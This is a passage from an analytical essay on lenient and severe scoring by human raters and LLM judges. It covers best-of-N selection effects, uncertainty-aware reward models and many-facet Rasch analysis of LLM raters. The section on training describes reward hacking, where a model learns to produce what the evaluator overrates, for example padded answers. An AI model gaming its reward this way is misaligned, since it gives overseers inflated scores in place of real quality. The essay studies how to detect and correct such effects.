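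Raters may also score leniently to protect themselves. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply, and attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate once it became public. They explain this by the bad consequences a rater can face for giving negative feedback, which don't depend on how sure the rater is.

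### Do the assumptions hold for AI evaluators?

The manager in Golman and Bhatia's model has a range of beliefs about an employee and picks a rating from the upper part of that range. An LLM judge's probabilities for the possible scores resemble such a range, but they are often concentrated almost entirely on one score. When one score has 99% of the probability, as it usually did for the Gemini judge of images and text, the median and the six-sevenths quantile are the same score, so unequal costs of error don't change the rating. The judge may be more uncertain than these probabilities suggest, but then that uncertainty would have to affect the score through something other than the probabilities.

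The model also works only if one kind of error is penalised more than the other. It is hard to see where that difference would come from in reward models, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't penalise an upward or downward shift that applies to a whole language. Neither error is penalised, so $\lambda$ has no meaning. Yet reward models show the clearest link between uncertainty and scores across languages.

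LLM judges could have learned something like a $\lambda$ above 1. Developers train them partly on human approval, and people may resent unfair criticism more than they mind undeserved praise, so a model could learn that low scores are riskier than high ones. This explanation is plausible, but it predicts leniency in general, and most of the judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit were severe.

GPT-5-mini's ratings in the typing task are evidence against a built-in asymmetry, at least for that model. It saw one page per worker, which leaves an uncertainty of about 11 points, so even a $\lambda$ of 1.5 would have added nearly 3 points to every rating. But the line fitted to its ratings gives a worker with an average page result almost exactly the average rating, and a bonus for the worker made no difference. For human supervisors with a bonus to hand out, it would take a $\lambda$ of just under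 4 to explain their leniency. However, GPT-5-mini could calculate a good estimate from the number, average and standard deviation it was given, and there is no such formula for judging a doubtful argument in Hindi.

A judge might also accept whatever it cannot refute. Suppose it starts at 10 and takes off points for each flaw it finds. In English it finds flaws worth 80% of the points an answer should lose, and in Hindi only 50%. An answer worth 2 then scores 3.6 in English and 6 in Hindi, while an answer worth 9 scores 9.2 in English and 9.5 in Hindi. The judge looks more lenient in the less familiar language, especially towards weak answers, like a manager with a high $\lambda$. But it isn't weighing the costs of different errors, and it may not be uncertain about its scores, since it has no sign of the flaws it missed.

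This habit differs from Golman and Bhatia's model in its effect on good work. Missing more flaws never lowers a score, whereas in their model greater noise lowers the ratings of Alice's best employees. Missed flaws alone therefore can't explain the lower scores that Son and colleagues found for good reading tests.

### Same behaviour, same formula or same cause?

The analogy between human and AI raters could mean that they behave alike, that the same formula describes both, or that they behave alike for the same reason. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

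There is some evidence that AI evaluators, like people, give the benefit of the doubt. People gave it to doubtful sellers, and Zhou and colleagues' evaluators gave higher average scores in languages where several measures of uncertainty were higher. But the human findings are about doubt over individual cases, where the evidence for AI evaluators is weakest. A rater with a $\lambda$ above 1 should round up a doubtful answer in English as well as in Hindi. In Zhou and colleagues' chat data, however, higher negative log-likelihood mostly went with lower scores within a language. Negative log-likelihood is a poor guide to doubt about a score, so this result neither supports nor refutes the analogy.

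The reward models' scores were both higher and more compressed in Hindi than in English. This partly supports Golman and Bhatia's formula, which predicts both effects, but shrinkage combined with an upward shift from any other source would produce the same pattern. The LLM judges fit the formula less well, since they clearly showed only the upward shift.

A fairer test would check whether judges that are lenient overall become more lenient when they are less certain, and whether severe judges become more severe. The formula predicts this because $\lambda$ sets both the direction of a rater's overall bias and whether scores rise or fall as uncertainty grows. Explaining a severe judge whose scores rise with uncertainty would take a second source of severity, which would make the formula much less appealing. The test needs reliable reference scores in every language, which Zhou and colleagues'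 comparison of translations does not provide.

The evidence does not establish that leniency has the same cause in human and AI raters. Sympathy, the wish to motivate and the fear of a bad reaction all depend on a relationship between the rater and the person being rated. An evaluator that scores text for a benchmark has no such relationship, and the one supplied in the typing task did not affect GPT-5-mini. The remaining explanation is that AI evaluators learned in training to treat scoring too low as a worse error than scoring too high. Researchers could look for this by changing the costs of each error in the prompt.

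Instructions about doubtful cases do seem to affect people's judgments. Golman and Bhatia cite a 1988 study by MacCoun and Kerr, in which jurors were more lenient when they had to reach a unanimous verdict than when they decided alone. This happened when the standard was proof beyond reasonable doubt, but not when it was the balance of the evidence. Golman and Bhatia suggest that hearing other opinions made jurors less certain, and that only the reasonable-doubt standard made a wrongful conviction a worse error than a wrongful acquittal.

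One version of an LLM judge's prompt could state that underrating an answer is six times as bad as overrating it, and another could state the reverse. With the numbers from Alice's example, and a noise of 6 in English and 12 in Hindi, an answer worth 50 would score 55.1 in English and 57.1 in Hindi under the first prompt. Under the second it would score 44.9 and 42.9, so the judge would go from scoring Hindi more generously than English to scoring it more harshly. A judge that took the second prompt only as an order to be strict would lower both scores equally and leave the gap between the languages unchanged. If a judge missed a flaw and noticed no reason for doubt, neither prompt should change the score much.

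## Selection of high scores as an explanation

Central tendency and unequal penalties for error affect how an evaluator scores a single response. Scores can also be too high because of how developers use them afterwards. If developers keep only the highest-scoring response, or train a model to produce higher-scoring responses, they favour responses that the evaluator happened to overrate. This inflates the scores they see even if the evaluator's errors average zero.

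### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers that all deserve a 5, and an evaluator gives each one the right score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average score will be about 5. But the largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77, so a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer, a method called *best-of-N selection*, gets one with an expected score of 6.77 even though it is no better than the other 15.

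Selecting the highest-scoring answer can favor overrated answers even when the evaluator scores consistently. A reward model normally gives the same text the same reward every time, but it may overrate one answer by a point and underrate the next. Scoring the answers again would repeat the same errors and select the same answer.

When answers differ in quality, selection does find better ones, but it still exaggerates how good they are. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the exaggeration. In the symbols of the shrinkage formula, with $\sigma$ for the spread of true quality, $\tau$ for the spread of the errors and $w$ for the weight on the impression, the winner's score is too high by an average of

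$$\kappa_N\,(1-w)\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the highest of 16 scores is on average 2.50 points above the mean score. Half of that lead is luck, and multiplying the lead by $w$ removes that half on average. The shrinkage that pulls a rater's scores toward the average therefore also corrects for selection.

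Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The system kept a rewrite if it led to more correct answers on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These scores were counts of correct answers, so no rater's leniency could have inflated them. In a related analysis with 16 items, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the true figure.

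A pass mark also selects responses, even when the evaluator considers them one at a time. A response that deserves a score one standard deviation below the pass mark passes only if error raises its score by more than that. Hu and Tang calculate that the errors average zero across all such responses but 1.53 standard deviations among those that pass.

### When some scores are noisier than others

If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 2 for eight of the 16 answers and 1 for the rest, the winner's expected excess rises from 1.77 to 2.94, even though the errors still average zero in both halves. The winner comes from the noisier half about 86% of the time. Someone who examined only the winners would find that most had very high scores and uncertain ratings, and might conclude that the evaluator was lenient when uncertain.

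Selection can also choose worse answers when some groups of answers have noisier scores than others. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) that if scores are normally distributed and there are enough candidates, the highest-scoring answer nearly always comes from the group with the wider spread, even if that group's average is lower. Suppose correct answers score 0.8 points higher than wrong ones on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers' scores and 1.5 for wrong answers' scores. With two of each, the highest-scoring correct answer averages 0.52 points more than the highest-scoring wrong one, but with 100 of each, it averages 0.45 points less.

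In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in real reward models, using sets of 32 responses to prompts in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Failures were rare and all occurred in coding, but sets of 32 can't rule out a decline that begins with more candidates. In their simulations, adding candidates could make selection worse even when the evaluator's ranking accuracy was as high as 83%.

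### Telling selection from leniency

Researchers can distinguish selection from leniency by averaging the evaluator's errors over all the responses, including those that were not selected. The average is positive if the evaluator is lenient and near zero if it makes only random errors. The table applies this test to the example of 16 equally good answers.

| Evaluator | Average error, all answers | Average error, winner |
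|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, noise of 1 | 0 | +1.77 |
| Unbiased, noise of 1 for half and 2 for half | 0 | +2.94 |
| Lenient by 1.77 points, no noise | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| Lenient by 1 point, noise of 1 | +1 | +2.77 |

Researchers cannot distinguish the first and third evaluators by their winners' average error. To test for leniency *under uncertainty*, they would calculate the average error separately for responses with certain and uncertain scores. In the second row, this average is zero for both halves. The test needs trusted scores for a random sample of the responses, including those the evaluator scored low.

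Selection can't explain the shifts in the 23-language study, because Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of all the responses they tested. Every language had translations of the same responses, and nobody picked them for their high scores. Larger random errors in Hindi would have made the scores vary more without raising their average. But the reward models' scores varied less in Hindi than in English.

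Selection matters more for anyone who uses these evaluators to choose or train models, because it can inflate scores beyond any effect of leniency.

### From choosing responses to training on them

Training a model to raise its score works like repeated selection. Each round makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model learns to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

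*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2023, Gao and colleagues showed that as training continued, the score from the reward model used in training diverged from the score of a stronger model that stood in for human judgment. Coste and colleagues then trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that such ensembles helped, but noted that the models in an ensemble could share the same errors.

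Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste's rules from one formula, which assumes that an adversary can make the reward worse but pays a price for departing from what the reward models suggest. If the possible rewards for a response follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the adjusted reward is

$$m-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty disappears and only the average is left. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the full formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as $\beta$ shrinks.

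With $\beta=1$, this penalty takes 0.5 points off each answer in the quieter half of the example and 2 points off each answer in the noisier half. The noisier half's share of the winners then falls from 86% to about 46%, close to its 50% share of the answers.

### Three ways to act on uncertainty

Recent methods differ in how they estimate uncertainty and how they use it. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, a model that learns from ordinary preference pairs to give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. PURM treats a response as uncertain if its range of likely rewards overlaps heavily with those of other responses, and subtracts ten times the average overlap from the reward as a penalty.

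In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PURM and several other reward models, and GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. With a standard reward model, the trained model's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 training steps and then declined. With PURM, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. The best result from an ensemble of five reward models was 50.3%, using the lowest of the five scores.

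However, for a given standard deviation, a response with an unusually high mean reward overlaps less with the others, so PURM rates it as more certain. A response with an absurdly high reward could therefore avoid most of the penalty.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) keep the reward unchanged but multiply the usual training penalty for departing from the starting model by the variance of each response's reward. The model therefore changes less where the reward is uncertain. In one test, they estimated the variance from ten reward models and trained GPT-2 with their method 80 times and without it 80 times. A larger reward model provided the "true" reward. The share of trained models that were worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, but the mean reward hardly changed (0.34 compared with 0.31, not a significant difference).

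The method also lowered this risk in six tests with prompted LLM judges, from 18–48% to 6–41%, while mean rewards again stayed about the same. Each judge gave a range of scores, and the tests treated the midpoint as the true reward. They therefore show that the method protects against random variation within the range, but not whether it protects against a judge whose whole range is too high.

A third approach gives uncertain responses less influence on training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the reward model predicts a range for each reward. Pan and colleagues set the width of the ranges using held-out data, so that about 90% of them contain the actual rating, a technique called conformal prediction. They then convert the width into a noise variance $\tau_i^2$ for response $i$ and multiply the response's training signal by

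$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau_i^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of true rewards within the group. This is the shrinkage weight again, calculated separately for each response.

They illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer gets a reward of 8 and a padded one gets 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. Standard GRPO training then discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the padded one. The new weight would nearly remove the padded answer's influence. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean of 9, so training still discourages the good answer.

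Pan and colleagues tested how well the ranges identify reliable rewards. On the HelpSteer dataset, predicted rewards explained 54.3% of the variation in actual ratings for the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges, compared with 52.7% for the best competing methods and 35.7% for a random half. Their method reached 79.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 77.0% for its best competitor, and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 95.5%. They also claim that the method reduces reward hacking, but these results cover only reward prediction, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of training to future work.

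None of these ways of estimating uncertainty is an established standard. *RewardUQ* compares four common types of uncertainty-aware reward model and finds that none is consistently best. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the type.

### What a penalty costs

A penalty for unfamiliar answers can prevent large losses in accuracy when the evaluator is poor. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, and an older reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. When they subtracted the penalty, accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of more difficult reasoning tasks, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer raised it to 22.1%, which suggests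 that the reward model did more harm than good on those tasks.

The variance penalty also lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar answers. Suppose an excellent unfamiliar answer is worth 8 with a noise of 2, and a familiar one is worth 7 with a noise of 1. With the penalty at $\beta=1$, their average scores are 6 and 6.5, so the worse answer usually wins. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method as too cautious because it blocks better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty partly rewards familiar formatting. In one of their examples, it moved a correct, conventionally formatted answer from 976th place out of 1,000 to first, and it could move a correct answer in an unusual format down just as far.

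A strong penalty can also stop a model from learning. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues raised PURM's penalty from 10 to 50 times the overlap, the model they were training stopped exploring and failed to learn a stable way of answering.

The same problem arises across languages. PURM reported more uncertainty on Chinese and Japanese data than on the English chat data used for comparison. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty would lower rewards in those languages whether or not the reward model had scored responses in them too high.

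### Why a penalty does not measure severity

The variance of reward models' scores doesn't show whether the scores are too lenient or too severe, so a penalty based on variance can't reliably correct either error. If ten reward models all give a 7 to an answer that deserves a 5, the variance and the penalty are both zero, although the scores are two points too high. If their scores vary widely but average the correct 5, the penalty lowers a score that was right on average. If the models are uncertain and already too severe, the penalty increases the error.

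The developer's attitude to risk determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of their formula, which adds $s^2/2\beta$ to the reward. Both versions use the same mean and variance, so a developer can't tell from them whether the evaluator has been lenient or severe.

Even the variance across an ensemble of reward models can be misleading. *RewardUQ* notes that preference training does not fix each reward model's zero point, so a constant gap between the ensemble's members counts as uncertainty unless developers centre the rewards first. But centring each model's rewards on zero also removes any overall leniency or severity. To estimate severity, researchers have to compare an evaluator's scores with other raters' scores for the same work, or with scores they trust.

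## The many-facet Rasch model and how it estimates severity

Exam researchers estimate severity by comparing the scores that different raters give to the same work, usually with the *many-facet Rasch model* (MFRM). A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the quality of the work, the rater or the scoring criterion. The model measures all facets on one scale.

The model grew out of a simpler one for tests with right and wrong answers. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. David Andrich extended the idea to rating scales in 1978, and John Linacre published the first full account of a version with raters in 1989. In *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) compare the model's purpose to finding the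 best diver in a competition, regardless of which dives each diver performed and which judges scored them.

### The formula

Suppose a rater scores an answer on one criterion. The model describes how likely a score of $k$ is, compared with the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\alpha-\delta-\tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of a score of $k$, and the other symbols are:

- $\theta$, the quality of the answer
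- $\alpha$, the severity of the rater, which is positive for a severe rater and negative for a lenient one
- $\delta$, the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher for criteria on which answers rarely score well
- $\tau_k$, the threshold for a score of $k$, which measures how hard it is to get a $k$ instead of a $k-1$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in *logits*. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely. At 1 logit the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and at −1 logit the reverse is true.

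Since the formula only adds and subtracts, raising severity by one logit affects a score exactly as much as lowering quality by one logit. A single low score therefore can't show whether the rater was harsh or the answer was poor. Separating the two requires other scores from the same rater and other scores for the same answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 5, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The answer's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the rater's severity are all 0.

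The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5, so a 2 is $e^{1.5}$ = 4.48 times as likely as a 1. A 3 is 1.65 times as likely as a 2, a 4 is 0.61 times as likely as a 3, and a 5 is 0.22 times as likely as a 4. Multiplying these ratios in sequence gives the five scores relative weights of 1, 4.48, 7.39, 4.48 and 1. Dividing each score's weight by the total of 18.35 gives that score's probability. The table includes two other raters scoring the same answer.

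| Rater's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| 0 (average) | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |
| +1 (severe) | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.13 |

The expected score is the average over many answers of this quality. Individual scores vary a lot, and even the severe rater gives such an answer a 4 or a 5 about 6% of the time.

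Expected scores for better and worse answers follow from the same calculation:

| Quality of answer | Severe rater (+1) | Average rater (0) | Lenient rater (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1.52 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 2.13 | 3.00 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.87 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 3.87 | 4.48 | 4.79 |

The lenient rater is one logit more generous than the average rater at every quality level, but this adds 0.87 points to the score of an answer of quality 0 and only 0.31 points to one of quality 2, because the scale stops at 5. Subtracting a fixed 0.87 points from all the lenient rater's scores would lower the quality-2 answer from 4.79 to 3.92, well below the 4.48 an average rater would give it. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore gives the same result as correcting in logits in the middle of the scale, but a different one near the ends.

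### Adjusted scores

An *adjusted score* (or fair average) is the expected score from a rater of average severity. To find it, the model estimates the answer's quality, then looks up the average rater's expected score for that quality. Suppose the severe rater's scores for an answer average 3.00. In that rater's column, 3.00 corresponds to a quality of 1, for which the average rater's expected score is 3.87.

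If several raters scored the answer, the model finds the quality at which their expected scores add up to the total they gave. Suppose the severe rater and the average rater both give an answer a 3. At a quality of 0.5, their expected scores are 2.54 and 3.46, which add up to the 6 they gave. The adjusted score is the average rater's expected score, so it is 3.46 rather than 3.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, applies this to essays from TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored the essays on three criteria, using levels 2 to 5, and nearly every essay had two raters. One writer happened to get the two most severe raters. The six scores averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the adjusted score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another writer got two lenient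 raters, and the adjustment lowered the average from 4.50 to 4.12. A third got one severe and one lenient rater, who differed by two levels, and the adjustment hardly changed the average, from 3.83 to 3.88.

Adjustment would have changed the final level of 53 writers (17.3%), moving 41 down and 12 up. No independent measure of their German was available to confirm that the new levels were more accurate.

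The two severe raters had looked reliable by the usual checks, but they agreed partly because they were harsh in the same way. They gave the same level to 60% of the 20 essays they both scored, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84.

Linacre and colleagues found a more extreme case among 287 candidates for certification in preparing tissue samples for the microscope. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but after the model adjusted for their judges, their estimated abilities were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. With a pass mark of 30, raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

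### How estimation works

Suppose rater A's scores average 3.0 and rater B's average 3.9. If they scored different answers, B may be more lenient or may have scored better answers. If they also both scored the same 20 answers, and B's scores were higher on those, some of the difference must come from the raters.

The TestDaF data show why the overlap matters. The model estimated one rater's severity at +1.21 logits and another's at −1.02, so the second was much more lenient. The second rater's average score was still slightly lower, at 3.48 compared with 3.58, because that rater had weaker essays.

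Raters don't all have to score the same work. If rater A scores some of the same work as B, and B scores some of the same work as C, the model can compare A with C through B. In the TestDaF study, one rater scored two extra essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those 34 essays, the raters would have split into three groups with no work in common, and their severities could not have been compared across groups. Linacre and colleagues rotated 15 judges so that three judges scored each candidate, each judge scored five items, and the combinations kept changing. They warn against having each judge score a single item for every candidate, because a hard item would then be indistinguishable from a harsh judge.

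Even with good links, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every rater doesn't change $\theta-\alpha$, so every predicted score stays the same. Winsteps, the publisher of Facets, the usual program for fitting the model, compares choosing a zero to measuring mountains from sea level. By convention, the average rater and the average criterion are both set at 0, and the thresholds add up to 0. A severity of 0.5 then means half a logit harsher than the average of this group, and the estimate can't reveal any leniency that the whole group shares.

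Once the zero is fixed, the program finds the values that make the actual scores most probable. Linacre and colleagues used *joint maximum likelihood*, in which the program starts from rough guesses and calculates each rater's expected total. If a rater's actual total is lower, the program raises that rater's severity. It makes the same comparison for every answer, criterion and score category, and repeats the process until the expected and actual totals match.

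*Marginal maximum likelihood* estimates the severities by assuming that answer quality follows some distribution, usually a normal one, and averaging over it, rather than estimating each answer's quality at the same time. This avoids the joint method's tendency to spread its estimates too far apart when each answer has only a few scores, but it adds an assumption about how good the answers are.

In this model, total scores contain all the information about severity. If every rater scores every answer on every criterion, ranking the raters by average score therefore gives the same order as the model, with the most severe rater having the lowest average. The model is needed when raters score different work. It also provides standard errors and checks on whether a single severity value describes a rater well.

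### Standard errors and separation

In the worked example, one score for an answer of quality 0 has a variance of 0.92. The standard error of a severity estimate from $n$ such scores is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.92\,n}}$$

or about 1.04 logits for one score and 0.10 for 100. In the TestDaF study, the standard error was 0.30 for the most severe rater, who gave 60 scores, and 0.15 for the most lenient, who gave 204.

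An LLM judge that scores 10,000 answers would have a standard error of about 0.01, so almost any difference between two judges would be statistically significant. The size of the difference is then more informative than its significance. The standard error also covers only chance variation under one set of conditions, not the change that a new prompt might cause.

*Separation* compares the real differences between raters with the noise in the estimates. If $G$ is the standard deviation of the severities, after removing measurement error, divided by the typical standard error, then

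$$\text{distinct levels of severity}=\frac{4G+1}{3},\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{G^2}{1+G^2}$$

The TestDaF raters' severity estimates ranged from −2.24 to +2.40 logits, despite extensive training. Their separation was 6.42, which gives about nine distinct levels of severity and a reliability of 0.98. This high reliability means that the raters really differed in severity, so it is not the good sign it usually is in testing. Interchangeable raters would have a reliability close to 0.

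### Infit and outfit

Fit statistics measure how closely a rater's scores follow the model's predictions. For each score $x$, the model gives an expected score $e$ and a variance $v$. The two common statistics combine them differently:

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{(x-e)^2}{v},\qquad \text{infit}=\frac{\sum (x-e)^2}{\sum v}$$

A rater's infit and outfit mean-squares should both be close to 1. A value above 1 means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and a value below 1 means the scores are more predictable than the model expects. Linacre's rule of thumb is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, but many researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

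Outfit is very sensitive to a few highly unexpected scores. Suppose the average rater in the worked example gives a 1 to an answer of quality 3, for which the expected score is 4.79 and the variance is only 0.20. The squared error is 14.4, and dividing it by 0.20 gives 72. Among 100 otherwise ordinary scores, this one would raise outfit by about 0.7 but infit by only about 0.2. Infit is more sensitive to many moderately unexpected scores, so researchers usually rely on it more.

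### Signs of central tendency

In *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, Myford and Wolfe (2003) explain how to use the model to study central tendency, randomness, halo and differential leniency as well as overall severity. The main evidence for central tendency comes from fit statistics and from how often a rater uses each score.

A rater who gives nearly everything a 3 is easy to predict, so researchers including George Engelhard have treated a low infit as a sign of central tendency. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for Facets, does the same and also suggests estimating separate thresholds for each rater, which would reveal unusually frequent use of the middle categories.

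Low infit is an unreliable sign of rater centrality. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, recount an example from Myford and Wolfe (2004) in which a rater scores one person on ten traits that differ widely in difficulty. If the rater gives a middling score on every trait, the scores miss the expected highs and lows, and infit rises above 1. If the rater scores every trait accurately, the scores match the expected ones, and infit falls close to 0. The usual practice of treating low infit as a sign of centrality would therefore label the accurate rater as the central one.

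Jin and Eckes tested several alternatives on simulated raters whose central tendency they knew. Two model-based measures worked better than infit:

- The correlation between a rater's errors and the expected scores. A central rater scores strong work lower than expected and weak work higher, so the correlation is negative.
- The spread of the rater's own thresholds. A central rater's middle categories cover a wide range of quality, so the thresholds are far apart.

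The plain standard deviation of a rater's scores also did well. All three were most accurate with many examinees and criteria. In separate simulations, Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues found that threshold spread still identified central raters when many ratings were missing (*Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*).

The basic model adjusts scores only for severity, so detecting central tendency doesn't correct it. Jin and Eckes describe an extension, which Jin and Wang introduced in 2018, that multiplies all of a rater's thresholds by a number $\omega$ specific to that rater. A rater with an $\omega$ of 1 uses the scale in the ordinary way. With an $\omega$ of 2, the thresholds in the worked example become −3, −1, 1 and 3. An answer of quality 2 then has an expected score of 3.98 instead of 4.48, and one of quality −2 has an expected score of 2.02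 instead of 1.52. The rater's severity is 0 in both cases, so subtracting it would leave both errors in place.

### Ten LLMs and two human raters

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) applied the model to writing in Mandarin Chinese. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies, using prompts from a national exam. Two certified human raters and ten LLMs scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, both overall and on each of three traits: task completion, delivery and language use. One of the human raters first gave the LLMs scored examples and guidance. The LLMs ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, and all are well behind those of late 2026.

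The table gives the results for the overall scores. Each severity has a standard error of 0.11, close to what the formula above predicts for 120 scores.

| Rater | Severity | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | 1.01 |
| Human rater 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.18 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.10 | 1.07 |
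| ChatGPT 4 | +0.02 | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT 4o | +0.10 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +0.23 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 | +1.25 | 1.22 |

The second human rater and Gemini 2.0 differed in severity by 2.06 logits, which corresponds to about 1.4 points in their average scores. The twelve raters fall into about six distinct levels of severity, according to the separation formulas. The two humans were 0.61 logits apart, a larger gap than between most neighbouring models in the table.

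Jiao and colleagues describe ChatGPT 3.5 as lenient because its severity is more than 0.3 below zero, which is the average of a group that includes ten LLMs. But all ten LLMs were more severe than the two humans' average of −0.51, and on the trait scores every LLM was more severe than either human. These results therefore agree with Sunkavalli's finding that LLM judges mostly mark essays harshly, even though centring the severities on zero makes about half of the LLMs look lenient.

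The human raters had the lowest infit, which Jiao and colleagues take as a sign of slight central tendency. Greater consistency could explain it just as well. The LLMs supplied most of the scores, so they largely determined how much random variation the model predicted, and two careful raters whose scores varied less than that would also have a low infit. The correlation between errors and expected scores could help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

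At the other end, ChatGPT 3.5 had an infit of 1.36, partly because it scored the two email tasks differently and a single severity estimate averages over that difference. Its average score was 4.30 on the first task, the highest of any rater, but 3.13 on the second, the third-lowest, even though the second was the easiest of the four tasks overall.

Jiao and colleagues favour ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for their accuracy, consistency and smaller rater effects, although Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest infit in the table. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), adds that the sample is too small to rank the models or name a best one. Thirty students is the minimum that the Facets manual recommends.

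### LLM raters on a human scale

In their study of hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the zero point independent of the LLMs. They started from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. A model fitted to these ratings gave each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol held those values fixed while they fitted the LLMs' ratings, so the comments served as anchors and only the LLMs' severities and the thresholds could vary. The main comparison used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

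On this scale, a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. The nine LLMs' severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The odds of choosing a more hateful category over the one below it were 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4 as for a rater of severity 0, and 3.6 times as high for Llama.

Some of these estimates depended heavily on the prompt. When the questions came in reverse order, with genocide first, most of the models became more severe. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models. GPT-OSS 120B shifted the most, by about 0.6 logits. That would raise its severity from −0.76 to about −0.15 and remove most of its difference from the human raters. Asking each question in a separate prompt made MiniMax M2.5 less severe, lowering its estimate from −0.40 to −1.03.

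Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a model to the LLMs' ratings alone, without the human anchors. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But on three questions, about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. In the worked example, this would happen if the threshold for a 5 were 0 and the threshold for a 4 were 0.5. A 4 would then never be the most likely score. The LLMs still agreed well with one another about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect), so agreement statistics alone would not have revealed the problem.

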